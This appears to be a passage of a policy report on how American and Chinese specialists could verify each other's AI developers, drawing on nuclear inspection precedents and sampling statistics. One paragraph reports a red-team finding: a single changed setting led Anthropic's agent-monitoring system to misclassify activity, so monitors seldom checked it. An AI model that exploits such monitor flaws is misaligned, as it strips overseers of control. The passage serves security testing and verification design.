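Choosing the subject would be harder. A June 2026 American executive order set up a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release so that agencies can test its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test is classified because the thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do. The Americans therefore could not show China the cyber test their government considers most important.

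The Asia Society thinks that nuclear and biological weapons might be an easier subject, since neither government wants an AI system to help a third party build them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests in these areas involve sensitive national security information. Both are probably right, because the goal of preventing such help is much less secret than the details of how to build the weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration dealt with this problem by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs that left out the most secret ones. American and Chinese officials could do something similar, though they would have to leave out much more.

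The weakness of this opening is that neither side would know whether the other was using the protocol, because a government could sign and publish it without ever running the test.

### A joint laboratory on neutral ground

In a joint laboratory, each side could at least watch the other work. Singapore would be a plausible location, since its AI safety institute has already run secret tests on one of Google's models. The staff could begin with models whose weights anyone can download, so that neither country had to bring in anything secret. They could run the agreed protocol together and see where they disagreed about the results.

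The two countries could also try to fool each other's verification equipment. If a Chinese team tried for six months to hide a training run from an American power probe and failed, both governments would have better reason to trust the probe than if only its inventor had tested it. If the team succeeded, the Americans would know to improve the probe.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a back door (a secret way in) in equipment the two sides built together. They also describe how the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to take pictures, handled a similar worry. The country being photographed could inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or supply its own aircraft. A joint laboratory could likewise let each side take apart the other's equipment, or it could use machines that both sides had bought from an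 ordinary shop.

It is harder to stop people from learning useful things. In 1998 Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China, and in 2015 a team there published a neural network design that greatly advanced the field. This was excellent for science, but a similar result from a joint safety laboratory would make an American security official want to close the laboratory. The staff would also take their skills home, and either country's companies might hire them. The laboratory would need a narrow list of subjects, and even then some researchers would probably develop good ideas about other subjects.

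Moving to Singapore would not remove the legal problems. American export rules would still apply to unpublished technology that American staff brought with them, and some Chinese staff might need permission to leave China. But these are ordinary problems that a licence and a list of approved staff could solve.

The laboratory's main limitation is that it would produce no evidence about what either country's developers did at home. Its work could also go unused, like the plutonium detector, which the United States and Russia never agreed to use. A joint laboratory would still be a reasonable first step, because American and Russian scientists spent years on less sensitive work before Russia let Americans into its more sensitive sites. But AI may change too fast for such a slow approach to be much use.

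### Visitors at a working site

Only a visit to a working site could show an outsider how a developer behaves from day to day, but it would also expose the most. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence from publication to avoid helping other developers, some of which are based in China. It would therefore be unlikely to show a visitor from the Chinese government anything it would not publish, apart from a few records that reveal little about the models, such as the dates of tests or the approvals for moving weights.

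A Chinese company hosting an American visitor would have to protect different things than an American company hosting a Chinese visitor. If it publishes its model's weights, it may care more about hiding its supply of chips than the finished model. The visitor might have to work in an office far from the data centre, with records that left out the type and number of chips. This would protect the company, but the visitor could not use those records to check how much computing the company had done.

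Neither government seems close to accepting even this. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. In Shenzhen he also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi was more favourable to coordination in general, but nobody has tested that support by asking to visit DeepSeek.

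China might be more willing if it got something in return, most obviously better access to American chips. After the May summit, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the two countries' trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the AI talks, and it expected the talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China offers to work on safety in exchange for chips, because a country that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly.

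That argument is convincing for safety work but less so for access. A developer can let a visitor read the dates in a log without caring about safety. Minatom accepted closer monitoring of its uranium largely for the money, and that motive did not make the monitors' measurements any worse.

But chips may win less access in China than money did in Russia. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. The exchange would also be lopsided, because China would keep the chips for good but could stop the visits whenever it liked.

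## What the cases share, and a worked arrangement for an AI site

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to let specialists into each other's AI companies, six earlier arrangements would offer some terms to copy and several to avoid.

| Case | Purpose | Who got in | What stayed closed | What left the site | What the host gained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Cities Initiative, 1998–2006 | Civilian jobs and a smaller weapons complex | Americans with permits | Weapons institutes and plants | Unclassified project data and workforce figures | $4.7 million spent in Russia by the end of 2000 | About 370 jobs by then, mostly part-time; lapsed over liability |
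| Security for nuclear material, from 1993 | Preventing theft | American security teams | Most buildings in the weapons complex | Reports on equipment, occasionally photographs | Locks, alarms and payments | Shrank after 2014, unfinished |
| Uranium purchase, monitored 1996–2013 | Confirming that weapons uranium became fuel | American monitors | The shape and cutting of warhead parts | Measurements, copies of accounts and the fuel | About $13 billion | Russia diluted all 500 tonnes |
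| Warhead measurement trials, from 1996 | Finding ways to check warheads without revealing designs | Foreign scientists and practice inspectors | Designs and raw measurements | Pass or fail results | Joint research and a say in the equipment | Prototypes that no treaty has used |
| Biological site visits, 1991–1994 | Settling suspicions about germ weapons | American, British and Russian specialists | Russian military sites and some laboratories | Visitors' reports to their governments | Return visits | Suspicion persisted and the visits stopped |
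| Assessors inside AI companies, from 2026 | Checking safety practices | Groups the company accepted | At OpenAI, staff messages and much of the training | Redacted reports | Credibility and warning of faults | Several critical reports; a dispute over access at OpenAI |

### What went with lasting access

The uranium monitors did best, returning for more than 17 years, and Minatom would have risked its sales by shutting them out. Other hosts that kept letting foreigners in, such as the Russian navy and the Sarov weapons institute, also gained something from them, whereas Pfizer gained almost nothing.

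The uranium monitors also had a written right to a fixed number of visits, and the answer to their question was not secret. Visitors under the Nuclear Cities Initiative had only a promise of "timely access". The broad rules for the biological sites did not specify where a site ended or what would count as an innocent explanation.

Access can last a long time and still be inadequate. The American programme to secure nuclear material ran for about two decades. In 2001 GAO found that the Department of Energy had no way to monitor whether the programme's equipment kept working after installation, and in 2003 GAO reported that the equipment had helped protect only 32 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material.

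An AI company can get a list of its own mistakes from visitors, which Russian hosts seldom did. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. GovAI reports that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have had great difficulty noticing the flaw. Seven months later Anthropic let in six METR staff. But a company would gain less from a rival government's visitors, who might find the same flaw and keep it secret for their own hackers to use.

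Six cases can't show which of these features matters most. The uranium agreement combined money, easy measurement, written rights and reciprocity, so nobody can tell how it would have fared without one of them. Most of the cases also involved the United States and Russia in the 1990s, so a change in relations between the two governments could affect several at once. The cases also leave out governments that refused any access from the start, because there was no programme to study.

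Even a perfect pattern could be a coincidence. Suppose that three of six arrangements lasted, and that some feature was present in three of the six at random. The chance that it would match the three successes exactly is 1 in 20. A researcher who looked at ten unrelated features like this would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The case for copying the uranium agreement therefore has to rest mainly on what is known about how it worked, such as Minatom's interest in the sale, rather than on counting successes.

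### How an AI site differs from a nuclear city

Hecker and his colleagues already knew how to build a hydrogen bomb when they arrived at Sarov. A Russian design secret might have helped them improve one, but probably only after years of engineering. By contrast, if a visitor to an AI company learns that a small change in the training method made a model much better, the visitor's colleagues at home could try it the same week.

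GovAI points out that visitors can pick up such things by accident, by overhearing a conversation or seeing how engineers approach a problem. It also argues that, with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some respects be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor. This is a good argument for admitting an American assessor, but a much weaker one for admitting a foreign official whose job is to report to a rival government.

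Model weights are also harder to keep track of than uranium. A cylinder of uranium can be in only one place, so the monitors could seal it, weigh it and watch workers dilute it. Copying a model leaves the original in place. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a host has to worry about what visitors carry out. If the host promises to destroy a dangerous model, the visitors could watch an engineer delete it and still not know whether there was another copy.

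An AI developer can also move work to another city without moving any equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

One remedy it proposes is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but they couldn't exchange the much larger amounts needed to train a model jointly with chips elsewhere. Inspectors would need to see and monitor the equipment but not the code. This would limit training but deliberately leave ordinary use alone, so it would not stop a company from letting its engineers use an untested model at a site the visitors never saw.

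AI also changes much faster than weapons uranium, which was about 90 percent uranium-235 both when the monitors arrived in 1996 and when they left. METR tracks AI with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 110 days.

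The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At METR's rate of doubling every 110 days, this time horizon would grow to about 36 hours during the 45-day wait for a permit to a Russian nuclear city. Over a year, it would grow about tenfold.

These calculations depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point, which is fortunate because the doubling time is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put growth over 45 days between about 30 and 37 percent. One kind of systematic error could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reworked analysis could not rule out a further bias, which would arise if METR had given its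 harder tasks to more skilled people.

A safety test that is difficult for AI models when two governments sign an agreement could therefore be easy for the models their visitors later come to ask about. The governments would need to let specialists replace the test every few months without renegotiating the agreement.

### An illustrative arrangement

The following terms are illustrative. No government or company has proposed them as a package, and the numbers are invented unless they come from a named case. Suppose an American developer admits specialists chosen by the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer admits Americans on the same terms.

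The two sides would first write down the claims to be checked. The host might claim that it ran the agreed test on every model version before staff began using it, and that two people approved every transfer of weights out of secure storage. Visitors could check both claims largely from dates and names, without seeing test scores. The agreement would define "model version" and "staff use", because the British and Norwegians found in their warhead exercise that vague descriptions can ruin a visit. It would also name the records needed for each claim, a step the Nuclear Cities Initiative skipped with its mercury lamp project.

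Each government would nominate ten visitors, and the host could reject up to four without giving a reason. The right to reject is borrowed from international nuclear inspections. According to GovAI, a country must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. The limit of four would prevent the host from keeping everybody out.

Visitors could not have worked for an AI developer in the year before their visit, or join one in the year after. American law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. For AI visitors, the ban would have to cover the host's competitors too. These rules would not stop an intelligence officer with a respectable scientific career. The host should assume that the visitors' government will hear everything the visitors learn, and choose what to show them accordingly.

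The host would have 45 days to vet the visitors, as in the Nuclear Cities Initiative, but would do so only once a year. If it missed the deadline, the visitors' annual permit would take effect automatically. Once the permit was in effect, a visit would need only 24 hours' notice, the period used for the biological sites. The permit resembles the uranium monitors' permanent office at Novouralsk, but a company would probably find it easier to accept than a foreign office on its premises. The short notice would leave little time to fabricate six months of records.

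### The room, the records and the notes

The visitors would work in a locked room away from the engineers and the data centre, since this separation is the useful part of the Avangard arrangement. Bank inspections and court cases provide more detailed rules. GovAI notes that banks inspected by the European Central Bank must give the inspectors a lockable office and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent cases, experts examine a company's source code on the company's own secured computers, with a log of every session, and can't take copies away. Visitors to the AI site would work in the same way and leave their phones outside.

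To stop the host from rewriting its records before a visit, the agreement would require it to deposit a digital fingerprint of each week's records with a third party, perhaps in Singapore. These deposits would serve the same purpose as the seals that the uranium monitors left on containers between visits. Like a seal, a fingerprint can show whether anyone has tampered with the contents since, but not whether the record was true in the first place.

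The weights, training code, test questions, scores and number of chips would stay out of the room. This follows managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For instance, if a test record contained both a date and a score, the host could black out the score but would have to leave the date visible. If the date were also sensitive, the host would have to suggest other evidence that the test came first.

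Visitors could also interview a few employees, for example to ask an engineer when she first used a particular version. The agreement would promise that nobody would lose a job or face charges for answering honestly on the agreed subjects. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that employees would want that promise in writing, and a Chinese engineer would need it from the government as well as the company.

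Notes would stay in the room, in a safe that needed one key from the host and one from the visitors. A lawyer for the host would check anything the visitors wanted to take out, and only material on an agreed list could leave, such as the number of records examined and the faults found. GovAI's suggested options include having a third party keep the notes or having lawyers review them. The uranium monitors took copies of the plants' accounts home, but those accounts revealed little that was secret. An AI developer has more reason to be strict, though these rules can't stop visitors from remembering what they saw.

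### How many records to read

Suppose the developer's staff began using 1,000 model versions in six months, including the many small variants that engineers try out. The visitors receive a numbered list of all 1,000, choose some at random and ask for the test record of each. They start from the versions in use because a list of completed tests would leave out any version that nobody tested. A record is faulty if the test is missing, was run too late or was run on a different version.

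If a share *p* of the records is faulty and the visitors read *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5 percent faulty and 59 records read, the chance is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent. If only 1 percent were faulty, visitors reading 59 records would find a fault about 45 percent of the time, and they would need to read 299 to have a 95 percent chance.

Now suppose that the host may withhold 300 of the 1,000 records, and the visitors choose their 59 from the rest.

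| Where the 50 faulty records are | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 95 percent |
| Half among the withheld records | 88 percent |
| All among the withheld records | 0 |

In the last case, reading more would not help, because even if the visitors read all 700 available records and found nothing wrong, the 300 they were not allowed to see might all be faulty. If they read only 59 of the available records and found no faults, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 35 of the 700 (5 percent) were faulty. With the 300 unseen records included, the total could still be as high as 335.

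Changing the order would help. If the visitors chose 59 numbers from the full list before the host said which records it wanted to withhold, about 18 of their choices would fall among the 300. They could then report that they had read 41 records and that the host had refused to show them 18, so readers would at least know how much was missing.

A better rule would limit refusals. A company may have a few records that it can't show to foreigners, perhaps because they concern a model for a military customer, so suppose it can refuse two of the records the visitors choose. A dishonest company would use both refusals on faulty records. If the visitors chose 59 records, their chance of seeing a faulty one would drop from 95 percent to 57 percent. They would have to choose 124 to bring it back to 95 percent.

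Four visitors could check the records in four days if each record took an hour. By comparison, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which GovAI describes as often unreliable. They also couldn't question the model involved. The visitors would learn much less from checking a narrow claim about dates than METR learned from that investigation, but they could read all the evidence themselves.

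### Redactions and refusals

Before publication, the host would have ten days to remove anything on the agreed list of secrets. It could not remove the number of records the visitors had chosen, read, been refused or found faulty. This term is a response to Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's November assessment. The visitors would also follow METR's practice of describing the important evidence they could not discuss. Since the claims concern dates and approvals, there should be much less to remove than in a report on how fast AI is improving itself.

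A host might also fear that a court would order the visitors to disclose their notes. GovAI mentions a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The agreement could require the visitors to warn the host of any such order and to ask the court to keep the material confidential, though a court in either country might refuse.

Both sides would keep a shared log of every request and its outcome, which the Nuclear Cities Initiative seems to have lacked. The host would have to give a reason for each refusal made after the initial vetting, and "trade secret" alone would not be enough. GAO found that Russian officials in the Nuclear Cities Initiative gave much the same reason for withholding the business plan and financial information of a project that the two governments had already approved. The officials may have been right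 about the secrets, but without the plan the Americans could hardly judge whether the business would work.

If the visitors disputed a refusal, one official from each government would have 48 hours to settle it by telephone. A refused permit could then not prevent the discussion, as it may have done under the Nuclear Cities Initiative. If the two officials could not agree, the report would list the refusal as unresolved. Following the lesson of the Pfizer case, the visitors would not treat the refusal as proof of guilt.

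### Reciprocity and termination

As in the uranium agreement, each side would have the right to the same number of visits to check the same claims. The excluded systems could differ, since the two companies would have different secrets to protect. Neither side would have to use all its visits, and under the uranium agreement the Russians rarely did.

Reciprocity helped less at the biological sites, where each side used its visits to pursue old suspicions about the other, so the AI visitors could ask only about the agreed claims. This would sometimes frustrate visitors, who would have to raise anything alarming they noticed about another subject through the two governments. But a company that expected a general search would probably never let them in.

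The arrangement would start with one site in each country. Congress imposed a similar limit on the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Under the U.S. Code, the Department of Energy could not spend the programme's 2001 money on more than three cities and two production plants until 30 days after it had sent Congress an agreement with Russia. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that the House wanted to merge the initiative with its sister programme, while the Senate wanted to keep it separate and limited to three cities. An AI agreement should specify in advance what would allow a second site to join, such as two completed visits with no unresolved refusals, so that the host knows what its cooperation will lead to.

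The two governments would also settle liability before the first visit, because a dispute over it ended the Nuclear Cities Initiative. The visitors' government might pay for any loss its people caused deliberately, up to a fixed limit. A government is unlikely to accept a limit high enough to cover the full value of a stolen model, so the locked room would still be the company's main protection.

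Either side could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. The closing rules would follow those of the uranium agreement, with final documents, a last visit and 75 days for questions. The host would keep its records until the visitors had finished their report, and both sides would then destroy the notes in the safe.

GovAI also mentions a clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings come out. This might persuade a nervous company to try the arrangement, but a company with eight faulty records would have a strong reason to withdraw. If the agreement included the clause, the visitors should at least be able to publish the date of the withdrawal and the number of records they had read by then.

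### A claim it could check and one it could not

Suppose the host claims to have tested at least 95 percent of the model versions on its list before staff began using them. The visitors give 24 hours' notice, choose 124 numbers from the list and compare each version's test date with the date staff first had access to it. They also check each record against its deposited fingerprint. The host refuses to show two of the records, and the other 122 are in order. If more than 5 percent of the records had been faulty, the visitors would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault, so the result is good evidence for the claim.

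The host could still defeat the check by creating false records from the beginning and depositing their fingerprints on time. That would take planning and the silence of several employees, so it is much harder than altering records just before a visit. The result also doesn't show that the host tested every version. If the host had skipped one of 1,000 tests, the visitors would have had only about a 12 percent chance of choosing that record, and even then the host could have refused to show it.

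Under this arrangement, the visitors could not check a claim that the company has no untested model in use anywhere. A team in another city might be using a version that the host never put on the list. The visitors could read all 1,000 records without finding it, because they can choose only from the versions the host has declared. An employee might mention the unlisted model in an interview, but the visitors would have no right to inspect the other site.
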